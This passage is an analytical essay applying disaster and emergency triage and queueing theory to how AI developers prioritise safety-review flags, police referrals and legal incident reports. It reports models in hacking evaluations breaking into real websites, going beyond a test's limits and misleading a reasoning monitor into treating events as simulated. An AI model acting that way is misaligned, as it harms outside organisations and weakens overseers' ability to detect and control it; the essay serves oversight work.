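Someone who thinks stopping one attack is worth 99 needless police visits should want a referral whenever the chance of an attack is above 1%. If the police would stop only half of the attacks they heard about, the threshold rises to about 2%.

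Nobody can tell a 1% risk from a 2% risk by reading a conversation, so the formula is of little use for judging a single flag. It is more useful for writing the rules, because it shows why a developer needs a different threshold for each response. Closing a chat does an innocent user very little harm. A ban does more harm but can be appealed, and a police visit may be impossible to undo. OpenAI has begun to add milder responses. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes an upcoming change that will let ChatGPT end a conversation when a user keeps fixating on hurting someone.

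The formula also suggests a much lower threshold for pausing a developer's own test agents, because a needless pause costs so little.

### What a false alarm does to the person flagged

A paramedic who gives a red tag to someone with bruises does little harm to that person but more to the people who have to wait. When reviewers read a private conversation because of a false alarm, they also harm the person they wrongly suspect.

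The first loss is privacy. A former OpenAI reviewer told Pulitzer Center that the job had felt like reading people's diaries for a living. OpenAI limits what its reviewers can see and binds them to confidentiality, which makes leaks less likely, but a stranger still reads the conversations. In the example with six experts, they read the conversations of about 61 harmless users a day under the broad sort and 49 under the strict sort, so the strict sort does better on both privacy and urgent cases found. With ten experts, the broad sort finds two more urgent cases, but the experts also read the conversations of 49 more harmless users, or about 25 for each extra case.

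Some users may also stop confiding in a chatbot if they know that staff could read what they write and call the police. That might keep a few people from getting advice they need, though it is hard to know how many.

A police referral can have far more serious consequences. OpenAI cites two news reports as evidence that its referrals help. One concerns a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil, whom investigators accuse of spending two months discussing with ChatGPT how he would kill his eight-year-old son and attack the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry. According to Rijo, the authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and complains that investigators received only the farmer's messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

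The referral may have saved a child's life if the accusation is right, but if it is wrong, a man lost nearly two months of his freedom over things he typed. A trial may establish what he wrote and perhaps what he meant, but not what he would have done if nobody had intervened. A doctor who suspects overtriage can examine the patient and know within hours. A developer may never learn whether a referral was a false alarm, so it can't calculate overtriage for police referrals as a hospital can.

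The published numbers don't help much yet. OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or about two a day, and says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots. It has not said how many led to charges, how the total compares with earlier quarters or how many flags the referrals came from. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports of child sexual exploitation in the first half of the year, about 700 a day. An abuse image is itself evidence of a crime, whereas a referral about violence usually rests on a prediction, so the difference in volume does not mean that the company takes violence less seriously.

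OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report every six months from early 2027, with data on how well its safeguards work, but it has not committed to particular figures. Even complete data on referrals would not measure undertriage, because the missed cases are among the people reviewers chose not to refer. The company could estimate how many it missed by checking the names of people later charged with violent attacks against its closed cases. It found the second Tumbler Ridge account in a similar way, after the shooter's name became public. Routine searches of this kind would need their own limits, because the company would have to keep records on people reviewers had already cleared.

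### Reviewers who rarely find anything

False alarms can also make reviewers worse at recognising the urgent cases they do read. In visual search experiments, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Someone who finds a weapon in one suitcase X-ray in a thousand gets used to answering "no" and stops looking sooner than someone who finds one in every second X-ray. These experiments mostly use pictures, so it is uncertain how strongly the effect applies to people who read conversations or agents' records, but their work is just as monotonous.

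In the 1,000-flag example, 2% of the flags are urgent before sorting. Of the flags that reach the experts, 16% are urgent with the broad sort and 25% with the strict one. Suppose that, because of this difference, experts overlook 15% of the urgent cases under the broad sort and 5% under the strict one. Ten experts would then catch 15.3 of the broad sort's 18 urgent cases and 15.2 of the strict sort's 16, so the broad sort would lose almost all of its advantage. The two miss rates are invented, but a developer that ignores this effect will tend to set its sort too broadly.

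The problem is worst for people who audit the flags that a sort held back. With the broad sort, only 2 of those 884 flags are urgent. An auditor who reads hundreds of harmless flags in a row may well miss an urgent one, and the developer will then think its undertriage is lower than it is.

Airport security partly addresses the problem of missed weapons by inserting images of fake ones into the X-rays that screeners see and telling screeners afterwards whether they caught them. A developer could similarly plant invented urgent cases among the real flags to keep reviewers alert and measure how much they miss. If auditors catch 80% of the planted cases in a sample and find four real ones, the sample probably contained about five real cases. This correction works only if the planted cases are as hard to recognise as the real ones, but the developer has to model them on real cases that somebody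 has already recognised.

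## Which flag the next free reviewer should take

A reviewer who has just closed one case may find 18 red flags waiting. All of them look urgent after sorting, so somebody still has to decide which one the reviewer should take next. This second decision is called allocation.

Under START, ambulances take everyone with a red tag, then everyone with a yellow tag, then everyone with a green tag. Mills, Argon and colleagues (2014), in *ReSTART*, point out that this order stays the same however many ambulances there are. The order also does not account for how long each casualty will keep a crew busy. Like START, SALT has no rule for choosing between two people with red tags. Lerner and colleagues wrote that some people within each category clearly need treatment sooner than others, but did not recommend whom to take first.

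### When the worst injured should not go first

A red-tagged casualty's chance of survival starts falling at once. A yellow-tagged casualty can hold steady for a while and then decline quickly. If there are plenty of ambulances, taking the red-tagged casualties first does the yellow-tagged little harm. If there are very few, the yellow-tagged casualties may be dying by the time the last red-tagged one has left, even though many of them had better chances to begin with.

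Mills and colleagues kept START's colours but let the order of transport depend on the number of ambulances. When ambulances are very scarce, yellow casualties go first. In 9,000 simulated incidents, the method lowered the death rate among red and yellow casualties by about 9% on average, with results ranging from a 2% increase to a 21% reduction.

The Sacco Triage Method, described in *Application of a New Resource-Constrained Triage Method to Military-Age Victims* (Navin, Sacco and McGill, 2009), uses a score instead of colours. A responder scores breathing, pulse and movement from 0 to 4 each and adds them up, so a normal total is 12. The man on the bus who was taking 36 breaths a minute would score 10 if his pulse and movement were normal. People with that score after a crash or a fall have about a 98% chance of surviving, so he would have a low priority, although START gives him a red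 tag.

A computer then works out whom to send when. Let P(s, t) be the chance of survival for someone with score s who leaves in period t, and V(s, t) the number of such people sent in that period. The computer chooses the values of V that maximise expected survivors:

Sum over all s and t of P(s, t) × V(s, t)

The number of people sent in any period can't exceed the places available, and the number sent with any score can't exceed the number who have that score. Planning within these limits is a linear programme, a type of problem that software solves in seconds, so responders can update the plan when another ambulance arrives.

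Suppose two people have gunshot wounds. One place in an ambulance is available now, and another will be available in half an hour. The survival figures come from the method's tables.

| Casualty | START tag | Chance if sent now | Chance if sent in 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score 4 | Red | 13% | 4% |
| Score 7 | Yellow | 54% | 23% |

Sending the red casualty first gives 0.13 + 0.23 = 0.36 expected survivors. Sending the yellow one first gives 0.54 + 0.04 = 0.58.

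The difference grows as transport gets scarcer. In one study, Navin and colleagues simulated 60 casualties, half red and half yellow. With transport for 20 casualties every half hour, the Sacco method saved about 17 people, while START saved between 10.5 and 12.2, depending on the order within each colour. With transport for only 6 every half hour, the Sacco method saved about 11 and START between 1 and 4.

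These simulations could hardly have favoured START, because they counted survivors using the same survival estimates that the Sacco method maximises. Eleven experts estimated how fast people get worse, and the survival figures came from ordinary trauma patients in Pennsylvania. Better evidence comes from the half-million hospital records described earlier, in which the Sacco score predicted deaths slightly better than START.

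The method also faces practical objections. Lerner and colleagues called it a proprietary computer-based algorithm, and a trade article, HMP Global Learning Network's *A Disaster Doesn't Have to Be a Disaster*, described it as "patent-pending". The method's developers reply that anyone can calculate the score. They have also published priority lists for use without a computer, which came within about 6% of the best possible result in every simulation. But the lists change every half hour and depend on the type of wound and the travel time, which makes them hard to manage at a crash site.

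Crews may also resist it. In an exercise with 99 actors and mannequins, they scored 91.7% of casualties correctly with the Sacco method and sorted 71.0% correctly with START, according to *A Qualitative Assessment of Studies Evaluating the Classification Accuracy of Personnel*. They still preferred START, partly because they wrongly believed it was more accurate.

A developer would have less trouble with the arithmetic, since its flags are already on a computer. Comparable data would be harder to get. Navin and colleagues had the records of 99,369 patients, and no developer has published anything similar about what happens to people while a flag waits for review.

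### Harm per hour and review time

The published priority lists start with the person whose chance of survival would fall most over the next half hour. This works because every casualty takes up one place. Safety reviews vary much more in length. A reviewer may need ten minutes for a suicidal message but a whole day for an agent's session.

The c-mu rule from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, also takes account of the time a case needs. Under this rule, the reviewer takes the case with the highest c × μ, where c is the harm the case does for each hour it waits and μ (the Greek letter mu) is the number of such cases a reviewer could finish in an hour. This is the same as dividing harm per hour by review time.

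Suppose case A causes 10 units of harm an hour and takes two hours to review, while case B causes 4 units an hour and takes 15 minutes.

| Order | Harm from A | Harm from B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first | 10 × 2 = 20 | 4 × 2.25 = 9 | 29 |
| B first | 10 × 2.25 = 22.5 | 4 × 0.25 = 1 | 23.5 |

B should go first, even though A does more harm per hour, because B's score is 4 / 0.25 = 16 and A's is 10 / 2 = 5.

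The rule follows from comparing how much extra harm each case does while waiting for the other. If A goes first, B waits two extra hours and does 8 more units of harm. If B goes first, A waits an extra quarter of an hour and does 2.5 more. In general, for two cases with review times s₁ and s₂, the first should go ahead if c₂ × s₁ is less than c₁ × s₂, or equivalently if c₁ / s₁ is greater than c₂ / s₂. In a longer queue, swapping any two neighbours that are in the wrong order reduces the total harm, so the total is lowest when the queue runs from the highest score to the lowest.

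The estimates can be rough, because A should go ahead of B only if it does more than 32 units of harm an hour, over three times the estimate.

The proof assumes one reviewer, that each case does harm at a constant rate until its review ends, and that the review then stops the harm. The constant rate is the least realistic assumption. If 20 cases like B are waiting, the rule makes A wait five hours. That is sensible if A is a steady stream of fraud, but could be disastrous if A is someone who plans to take pills in three hours. *Improving Upon the generalized c-mu rule* (2025) describes a version for harm that changes with time, which uses each case's current harm. That wouldn't help the person with the pills either, because the current harm is low until it is too late. A developer should therefore take cases with a short time limit out of this ranking and handle them first.

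Pausing an agent also moves it down the queue, because its c falls close to zero. The reviewer can then go to someone who is still in danger.

Social media companies already order some of their reviews in a similar way. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) describes a system that ranks posts by predicted views, predicted severity and review time. *QUEST* (2021) lists the c-mu idea as "bang-per-buck", along with formulas that raise a post's priority the longer it has waited. These companies can use views as a convenient measure of harm, because a post does more damage the more people see it. An AI developer has no single equivalent and would need to agree on rough values for the harm done by an hour of fraud, an hour of unauthorised access and an hour of acute distress.

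### Harm that may grow or disappear

It is sometimes better to wait and see how a case develops. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from content moderation. In every period, one text post and one video arrive, and a reviewer can check only one item. An unchecked text post does 2 units of harm in each of five periods. An unchecked video does 3 units in its first period. After that, it is equally likely to do no further harm or to spread and do 6 units in each of the next four periods.

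A reviewer who ranks flags by current harm will always take the new video over the text post (3 units against 2), and so will one who ranks them by expected total harm (15 against 10). Text posts then never get read, which results in 10 units of harm per period. A better plan is to let each new video wait one period and read it only if it has started to spread. The wait adds 3 units of harm, but it frees half the periods for text posts, so the average harm falls to 8 units per period.

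Gocmen and colleagues turned this idea into a ranking formula and tested it on real YouTube view counts, with invented probabilities that each video broke the rules. The formula reduced harmful views by at least 3.6% compared with current methods. A platform could also use it to match those methods' results with 11% to 20% fewer review hours. Two of the researchers work at Meta, which employs reviewers of this kind. The team has not reported results from a live system.

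As in triage, a safety reviewer could let some flags wait. An agent that has just failed to open a locked folder may stop trying within minutes, and then its flag needs little attention. But waiting is safe only if whatever happens next can be undone, so it would be a poor choice when an agent can delete company records or when someone is in crisis.

### When the label may be wrong

A ranking based on labels also has to account for sorting errors. Suppose a real emergency does 24 units of harm an hour and takes two hours to review, so its score is 12. Suppose also that only a quarter of the flags marked red are real emergencies, and the rest are harmless and take half an hour to clear. The average red flag then does 6 units of harm an hour and takes 0.875 hours to review, so its score is about 7. The reviewer should take a routine fraud case with a score of 10 before the red flag, although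 ranking by label alone would put the red flag first.

Lee, Namkoong and Zeng (2024), in *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System*, proved that a correction of this kind is close to the best possible when reviewers are almost fully occupied and the harm per hour rises as a case waits. In their simulated review of real online comments, which a language model had labelled as toxic or not, the correction closed about 30% of the gap between using the model's labels and using the true ones. They also found that classifiers with similar accuracy could differ by 15% to 20% in the harm caused by delay, and that a less accurate classifier sometimes did better. A developer should therefore test a monitor together with the queue it feeds.

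Uncertain cases could also get their own place in the order. *Priority Assignment in Waiting-Line Problems Under Conditions of Misclassification* recommends a "mixed" group for cases that nobody can confidently place in either of two classes. Flags that a model marks red on one run and green on the next could go there, behind the clear reds and ahead of the greens.

Reviewers can also misjudge how long a case will take. *Scheduling with Service-Time Information* (2021) examines a system that puts short jobs ahead of long ones. It finds that misclassifying short jobs as long can wipe out the benefit of separating them, while misclassifying some long jobs as short does much less damage. If nobody can tell how long a review will take, it is safer to guess that it will be short.

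Sorting takes time. *Patient Triage and Prioritization Under Austere Conditions* considers a single medic who must choose between assessing another patient and starting treatment, when every assessment delays everyone's care. A lone reviewer on a night shift has the same choice, and with only three flags waiting, it is probably best to start reading them without sorting first.

### One reviewer per model or a shared pool

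So far the queue has had one reviewer, but a developer with several models must also decide who reviews which model's flags. Suppose it has five models and five reviewers, and each model's flags would keep one reviewer busy 80% of the time. Flags arrive at random, and review times vary widely around the same average.

If each reviewer handles one model, the average wait before a review starts is:

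Load / (1 − load) = 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 review times

If all five share one queue, a flag waits only when everyone is busy. A standard formula from telephone engineering, Erlang's, puts the chance of that at 55%. The average wait is that chance divided by the spare capacity, which is one reviewer:

0.55 / (5 − 4) = 0.55 review times

The six experts in the earlier example needed 40 minutes per case. At that speed, with the same staff and workload, flags would wait an average of 2 hours 40 minutes in separate queues and 22 minutes in a shared one. Separate queues are slower because one reviewer can be idle while a colleague has ten flags waiting.

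Lee and colleagues report that platforms commonly assign posts to individual reviewers at random, so that everyone gets a fair share of the disturbing ones. This creates separate queues and loses much of the benefit of pooling. A shared queue could also spread distressing cases fairly if the software tracked how many each reviewer had read.

The main argument against pooling is that reviewers get to know a model. Someone who has read hundreds of sessions from one coding agent knows its usual mistakes and which tools it should have. A reviewer who switches between five models will be slower, and small losses of speed matter a great deal when people are already busy 80% of the time:

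| Extra time per review in the pool | Average wait, in original review times |
|---|---|
| None | 0.55 |
| 10% | 1.3 |
| 15% | 2.3 |
| 20% | 5.4 |
| 25% | Grows without limit |

Separate queues, with a wait of 4, are better once pooling slows reviews by about 18%. A developer could measure the slowdown by timing reviewers on familiar and unfamiliar models. It should also count their errors, since a quick review is no use if the reviewer mistakes a new kind of misbehaviour for a normal one.

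A compromise is to give each reviewer a home model and let them help with other models when their own queue is empty. The order in which they help matters. *On Learning the cμ Rule in Single and Parallel Server Networks* (2018) warns that with several servers, the c-mu rule can let a queue grow forever even when there is enough capacity.

Reviewers who can handle several kinds of flag should generally leave a kind to colleagues who can review nothing else. Suppose Ana can review only chatbot flags, Ben can review both chatbot and agent flags, and each can read ten flags a day. Nine chatbot flags and eight agent flags arrive daily, so Ana and Ben have time for all 17. But if chatbot flags score higher and are reviewed first, and the two share them equally, Ben has time for only five or six agent flags, and the backlog grows by two or three a day. If Ana takes nearly all the chatbot flags,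 Ben can keep up with the agent flags.

A developer may also want to reserve someone for its newest or most capable model, whose behaviour it understands least. Suppose that model produces a tenth of the flags in the five-reviewer example. The waits, again in review times, would be:

| Arrangement | Newest model's flags | Other flags |
|---|---|---|
| One pool, first come, first served | 0.55 | 0.55 |
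| One pool, newest model's flags first | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| One reviewer for the newest model only, four for the rest | 0.67 | 2.0 |

Reserving a reviewer for the newest model makes even that model's flags wait longer than they would in an ordinary pool, because only one person can review them. Putting them at the front of a shared queue gets them reviewed much sooner and delays the other flags very little.

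A reserve still makes sense for building knowledge. One or two reviewers could study the new model before its release, take its flags first and help with other work in between. That other work should be limited to short reviews, so that they are soon free again. Once other reviewers have learned the model, its flags can join the general pool.

### Legal deadlines

Some flags have to move up the queue because the law sets deadlines for reporting incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which was signed in December 2025 and takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes a similar duty with a shorter deadline. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and its voluntary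 code of practice sets fixed deadlines for doing so.

| Rules | Incident | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| California | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| California | Other critical safety incidents | 15 days |
| New York | Safety incidents | 72 hours |
| EU code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
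| EU code | Death | 10 days |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, basic rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

These limits can conflict with the c-mu rule, for example when someone has stolen a copy of a model. The theft is over, so an extra hour's wait may do little measurable harm, and the investigation may take days. The rule therefore gives the case a low score, and reviewers could keep putting it off for quick ones until they break the law.

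A developer can avoid this by working back from the deadline. Suppose staff discover the theft at 9 a.m. on a Monday, so the EU report is due by 9 a.m. on Saturday. An expert needs 20 working hours to investigate, and a lawyer then needs 8 to write the report. If they work from nine to five, the expert has to start by 1 p.m. on Tuesday. The case can keep its normal place in the queue until then, when it moves to the front. The EU code allows a short initial report with details to follow, which can free the expert sooner.

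A legal limit can apply even when nobody has been hurt. Gomez and colleagues give an example from SB 53, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls. The deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The illustrative first-pass sort could tag such a flag yellow, or green if the session was over, so it would need a separate question about whether a reporting duty might apply.

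The reporting limits are a poor guide to urgency in other ways. Under the EU code, a company has 15 days to report serious harm to someone's health, but a person in danger tonight needs help within the hour. Staff who worry about fines may also take experts away from people whose cases the company has no duty to report.

The California and EU reporting periods start only when the developer discovers the incident or learns that its model was involved. A flag that nobody opens may therefore never start the reporting period, which gives a company a legal reason to leave its most worrying flags unread. Regulators could remove that incentive by also limiting how long a serious flag may go unread.

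## Continuous arrivals and sudden bursts

The train that crashed in California carried 262 people, so the paramedics knew roughly how many casualties they might have to sort. A developer's safety reviewers have no such limit on their caseload, because they may clear today's flags and find just as many tomorrow.

In the 1,000-flag example, six experts can clear 72 cases a day, and they receive 116 from the broad sort. They would finish a single batch of 116 on the second day, but if 116 arrive every day, the backlog grows by 44 a day. It reaches 220 after five days and about 16,000 after a year, which would take the experts more than seven months to clear even if no new flags arrived.

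### What ends a lasting shortage

Ordering the 116 cases better gets help to the urgent ones sooner, but 44 still go unread. The strict sort would cut the load to 65, which six experts can clear, but nobody would read the 4 urgent flags it holds back each day.

The developer needs ten experts to read everything the broad sort passes on. It could also reduce the load by improving its monitors. Of the 116 cases, 98 are false alarms, and raising specificity from 90% to about 94.5% would cut those to 54 and the total load to 72. Sometimes the best remedy is to fix the model. If one badly written instruction to a coding agent causes 50 flags a day, an engineer can remove both the flags and the misbehaviour by correcting it.

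Anthropic had a lasting shortage of review capacity in its training work. Models learn partly by practising in "environments", simulated tasks with automatic scoring, and a faulty environment can teach a model to cheat. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), by spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them. Monitors flagged suspect environments, but a person had to rule on each one, and faults began to appear faster than staff could filter or fix them.

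In April Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt its review process. During the freeze it flagged over 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only after repairs. The freeze gave reviewers time to catch up because it stopped new arrivals, which no ordering of the queue could have done. But Anthropic also found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, which kept flawed environments in training for longer.

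### How long low-priority flags wait

A team that can keep up on average may still leave some flags waiting a very long time. In 1954 the mathematician Alan Cobham published a formula for waiting times in a queue with priorities. Suppose a single reviewer always takes urgent flags first but never abandons a review halfway. The average waits are:

Urgent flags: R / (1 − u)

Other flags: R / [(1 − u)(1 − t)]

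Here u is the share of the reviewer's time spent on urgent flags, and t is the share spent on all flags. R is the average time a new flag waits for the reviewer to finish the current case.

If urgent flags take 30% of the reviewer's time and all flags together take 95%, urgent flags wait R / 0.7, or about 1.4 R. The others wait R / (0.7 × 0.05), or about 28.6 R, which is 20 times as long. The ratio of the two waits is 1 / (1 − t), so it depends only on how busy the reviewer is, not on how many flags are urgent.

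The table shows waits in working time for reviews that average 40 minutes but vary widely in length. Urgent flags take 30% of the reviewer's time in every row.

| Time taken by all flags | Urgent flags wait | Other flags wait | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 46 minutes | 3.8 hours | 5 |
| 90% | 51 minutes | 8.6 hours | 10 |
| 95% | 54 minutes | 18 hours | 20 |
| 99% | 57 minutes | 94 hours | 100 |

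The urgent flags' wait hardly changes with load. Even when flags arrive faster than the reviewer can read them, the urgent ones wait only about an hour, while the backlog of other flags grows without limit. A manager who watches only the urgent wait will therefore not notice the shortage. Triage can't get everything read in a lasting shortage. The best argument for it is that it can still protect the people in most danger, as long as the reviewer has time for all the urgent flags.

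Protecting urgent flags makes the others wait longer. At 95% utilization, flags would wait an average of 12.7 hours if the reviewer ignored priority. Priority cuts the average wait by nearly 12 hours for urgent flags and adds more than 5 hours for the others. Weighted by review time, the gains and losses are equal. The others' average wait of 18 working hours would also break the illustrative first-pass sort's rule that an expert reads yellow flags within the day.

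### Ageing rules

Under strict priority, a low-priority flag can wait forever. An ageing rule raises a flag's priority as it waits. For instance, urgent flags might gain 4 points an hour and other flags 1 point, and the reviewer would always take the flag with the most points. An ordinary flag that has waited eight hours then has the same priority as an urgent one that has waited two.

This rule makes urgent flags wait much longer when the reviewer is busy. Leonard Kleinrock, a computer scientist, extended Cobham's formula to rules of this kind. When the reviewer is busy 95% of the time, the rule raises the average wait for urgent flags from 54 minutes to 4.7 hours and lowers the wait for the others only from 18 hours to 16. If urgent flags gain 20 points an hour instead of 4, they wait 1.7 hours. The averages somewhat understate the benefit, because most of it goes to the flags that would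 have waited longest. Even so, few people would accept a delay of several hours for someone in danger.

The rule gets worse each week that a shortage lasts. Once ordinary flags have waited four weeks, a new urgent flag has to wait about one week before it moves ahead of them.

A developer could cap the points so that an ordinary flag never outranks an urgent one. It could also reserve some reviews for old flags, such as one of each expert's 12 per day. Neither rule guarantees that someone will read every flag when the backlog grows by 44 a day. Sending every overdue yellow flag to an expert, as the time trigger in secondary re-triage would, only lengthens the experts' queue.

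It would be more honest to give each flag a deadline. After a week, for example, a first-pass reviewer would take a second quick look at the flag and either raise its category or close it as unread. The developer would count the flags closed this way. If that number keeps rising, the developer needs more reviewers or better monitors.

### Emergency departments as a model

Hospital emergency departments face a stream of patients that never stops, so their everyday triage may suit safety review better than START does. Many American hospitals use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which has five levels. A triage nurse works through four questions:

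1. Does the patient need a life-saving treatment immediately? If so, the patient is level 1.
2. Is the situation high-risk, or is the patient newly confused, very drowsy, or in severe pain or distress? If so, the patient is level 2.
3. How many kinds of resources, such as blood tests, X-rays or an intravenous drip, will the patient need? Someone who needs none is level 5, and someone who needs one is level 4.
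4. For patients who need two or more, are the pulse, breathing rate or oxygen level outside safe limits? If so, the nurse considers level 2. Otherwise the patient is level 3.

| | START | ESI |
|---|---|---|
| Arrivals | One group at one scene | A continuous stream |
| Who sorts | Responders with brief training | Experienced nurses |
| Time per patient | About 30 seconds | A few minutes |
| Basis | Walking and four simple checks | Judgment of risk, expected resources and vital signs |
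| Patients with little chance of survival | Black tag if they do not breathe | Level 1, with full treatment |

A nurse using ESI would put the man with the small, deep chest wound in level 1 or 2 as soon as she saw it, even though he can walk. Using ESI's second question, a first-pass reviewer could also act on the school-doors message if software displayed the user's three weeks of questions about guns beside it.

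Hospitals use the third question, which has no counterpart in START, to estimate how much work a patient will need. They can then send people with minor problems to a "fast track", where a nurse or junior doctor can treat a cut finger in ten minutes. A developer could likewise give quick reviews their own queue and get some of the benefit of the c-mu rule without having to quantify harm.

ESI's main disadvantage is that it is slow. At three minutes each, 1,000 flags take 50 hours to sort, which is more than six people's shifts, so a developer could realistically use it only for flags that software or a model had already picked out. It also relies on nurses who have seen thousands of patients. Patients in a waiting room can tell the nurse if their pain gets worse, but reviewers get no such update about a flag waiting in the queue.

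Unlike ESI, the Manchester Triage System, which is common in Europe, sets a target time for seeing a doctor in each of its five categories: immediately, or within 10, 60, 120 or 240 minutes. Hospitals can use these targets to notice early that they are falling behind. But the targets do not add doctors, and many emergency departments remain crowded despite decades of careful triage.

Everyday triage therefore looks like the better model for routine safety review. But hospitals also keep a separate plan for disasters, and developers need one too, because a single cause can affect many models or sessions at once.

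### A burst of discoveries in summer 2026

The company Irregular tests models' hacking skills for several AI developers. In one test, a model had to break into an invented company whose name happened to match a real website. The test machines also had an internet connection they should not have had. Some models attacked the real site, apparently taking it for part of the exercise.

*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all disclosed break-ins caused by the same problem. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to a single test scenario. Anthropic counted three scenarios across its first three incidents, but Irregular had built all three, and all had the same unintended connection.

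| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models broke into Hugging Face |
| 23 to 24 July | Anthropic searches its records and finds three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic tells Irregular |
| 29 July | Irregular tells OpenAI that its models were affected too |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its findings |
| 6 August | Fortune reports Meta's confirmation of a similar incident |
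| August | Anthropic finds a fourth incident |
| 18 September | Google's incident becomes public |

The break-ins were months old. Google's dated from May, and Anthropic's fourth incident from January. Unlike casualties in a train crash, these cases had occurred at different times and stayed unnoticed in the records until one company's announcement prompted others to look. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) notes that the two affected organisations the company could reach had not detected the activity.

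New incidents can also arrive while staff are still working on an earlier one. OpenAI had three investigations in just over two weeks. It began investigating its own agents on 19 July and heard from Irregular ten days later. On 3 August, according to OpenAI (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute told the company about a separate case in which an OpenAI model had gone beyond the limits of one of the institute's tests.

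### Searching the old records

Anthropic has published the most detail about its search. It started with 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. Reading them at one minute each would have taken 59 people a full working week. The company used AI agents instead and identified the three incidents on the second day.

Random sampling would have been a poor substitute because only six of the runs involved a break-in. A reviewer would have had to read about 55,000 runs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Before the incidents, Anthropic had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of test records.

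Ordinary security software does not solve the problem, because much of the expected behaviour in a hacking test looks like an attack. The firm Irregular explains that existing monitoring tools flag most of what the models are supposed to do. Real break-ins occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Irregular considers manual review of the logs insufficient but necessary.

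Anthropic's quick search missed some records. In August, while gathering material for METR to investigate, staff came across another set of runs with internet access, which contained the fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records from many kinds of testing and training. A simple scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, picked out 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those, a job that would have taken more than 70 people a year at one minute per record.

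The wider search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. That is reassuring, but with only four cases, a search that catches just 47% of such incidents would still have a 5% chance of catching them all. Staff also already knew what these incidents looked like, and Claude was judging the work of other Claude models. When Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads models' written reasoning, the monitor missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated.

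The slower review also served as a re-triage that moved the incidents to a higher category. In July the company thought they were closer to operational failures than to misaligned behaviour by its models. In September it concluded that the models had been reckless and had discounted evidence that their targets were real. It attributed the earlier judgment partly to its wish to disclose quickly.

No headcount for Anthropic's search appears to be public, and the nearest figure concerns OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes three outside investigators who spent six days at the company, each with more than 400 transcripts to review. They returned twice after their first visit, and on the second return they worked with a more complete set of records.

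Both investigations began with incomplete records. Before searching its own records, a developer should list every place where relevant runs might be stored and have someone outside the team check the list, because even flawless reviewers would miss cases in files they never opened.

Much less is known about the other two companies. Meta said it was investigating and promised a full retrospective, according to Fortune (2026). Senjo (2026) reports in *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* that Google learned of its three break-ins from Irregular in late July and made them public only after the Wall Street Journal asked. Google argued that the incidents did not warrant disclosure because the model had done no damage and had stopped when it realised its mistake. Even if Google is right, an early announcement can prompt useful searches elsewhere. OpenAI's announcement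 led to Anthropic's search, and two days after Anthropic contacted Irregular, Irregular contacted OpenAI.

### A surge mode

A team working near capacity recovers slowly from a burst. Suppose the six experts use the strict sort, so they receive 65 cases a day and can clear 72. If one faulty update then produces 1,000 extra cases, the experts will need 143 days to clear them with their spare capacity of 7 a day. With 20 borrowed reviewers working at half an expert's speed, the team could finish in eight days.

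A developer could plan for this with a surge mode, a set of temporary rules that staff agree on in advance. The surge mode described below is a proposal, though most of its parts have some precedent at AI developers.

A burst of flags could trigger surge mode. With an average of 65 cases a day, random variation alone would push the count above 72 on about one day in six, so 72 is too low a threshold. If flags arrived independently, 90 or more would come in on fewer than one day a year, so the flags on such a day probably have a common cause. Some bursts begin with very few flags, so staff should also be able to start surge mode when the same serious problem turns up in two models, or when another company announces an incident that could have happened at their own. An announcement of that kind prompted Anthropic's search.

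The person on duty should be able to declare a surge without asking the team whose work will stop. In Britain, the first ambulance crew at a disaster can declare a major incident. If coordination between supposedly separate agents had been a trigger for declaring a surge at OpenAI, the on-call staff could not have let the hacking test continue in June. Some declarations will be needless, so a manager should be able to cancel one by giving a written reason.

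An organization that declares a surge should first stop whatever may be causing the harm. Anthropic halted its hacking tests on the day it saw that Claude might have had internet access, before it had confirmed any break-in. The AI Security Institute stopped its tests and contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it, although the tests had been running for three days by then. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company delayed major training runs after the incident and locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible.

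Other work has to stop to free people for a burst. In a security drive that began in April, before any of these incidents came to light, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. Engineers can probably learn to sort agents' sessions with a short list of yes-or-no questions, especially if they have practised beforehand. They should not take over conversations about suicide or violence. The specialists who handle those should carry on as usual, so that a burst of old test records does not delay help for someone in immediate danger.

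Borrowed reviewers will get through the work faster if someone first groups the flags by cause. If 900 of the 1,000 extra cases come from the same faulty update, one expert can study a few dozen closely and write instructions for handling the rest. Each of those still needs a brief look, since one may contain something worse.

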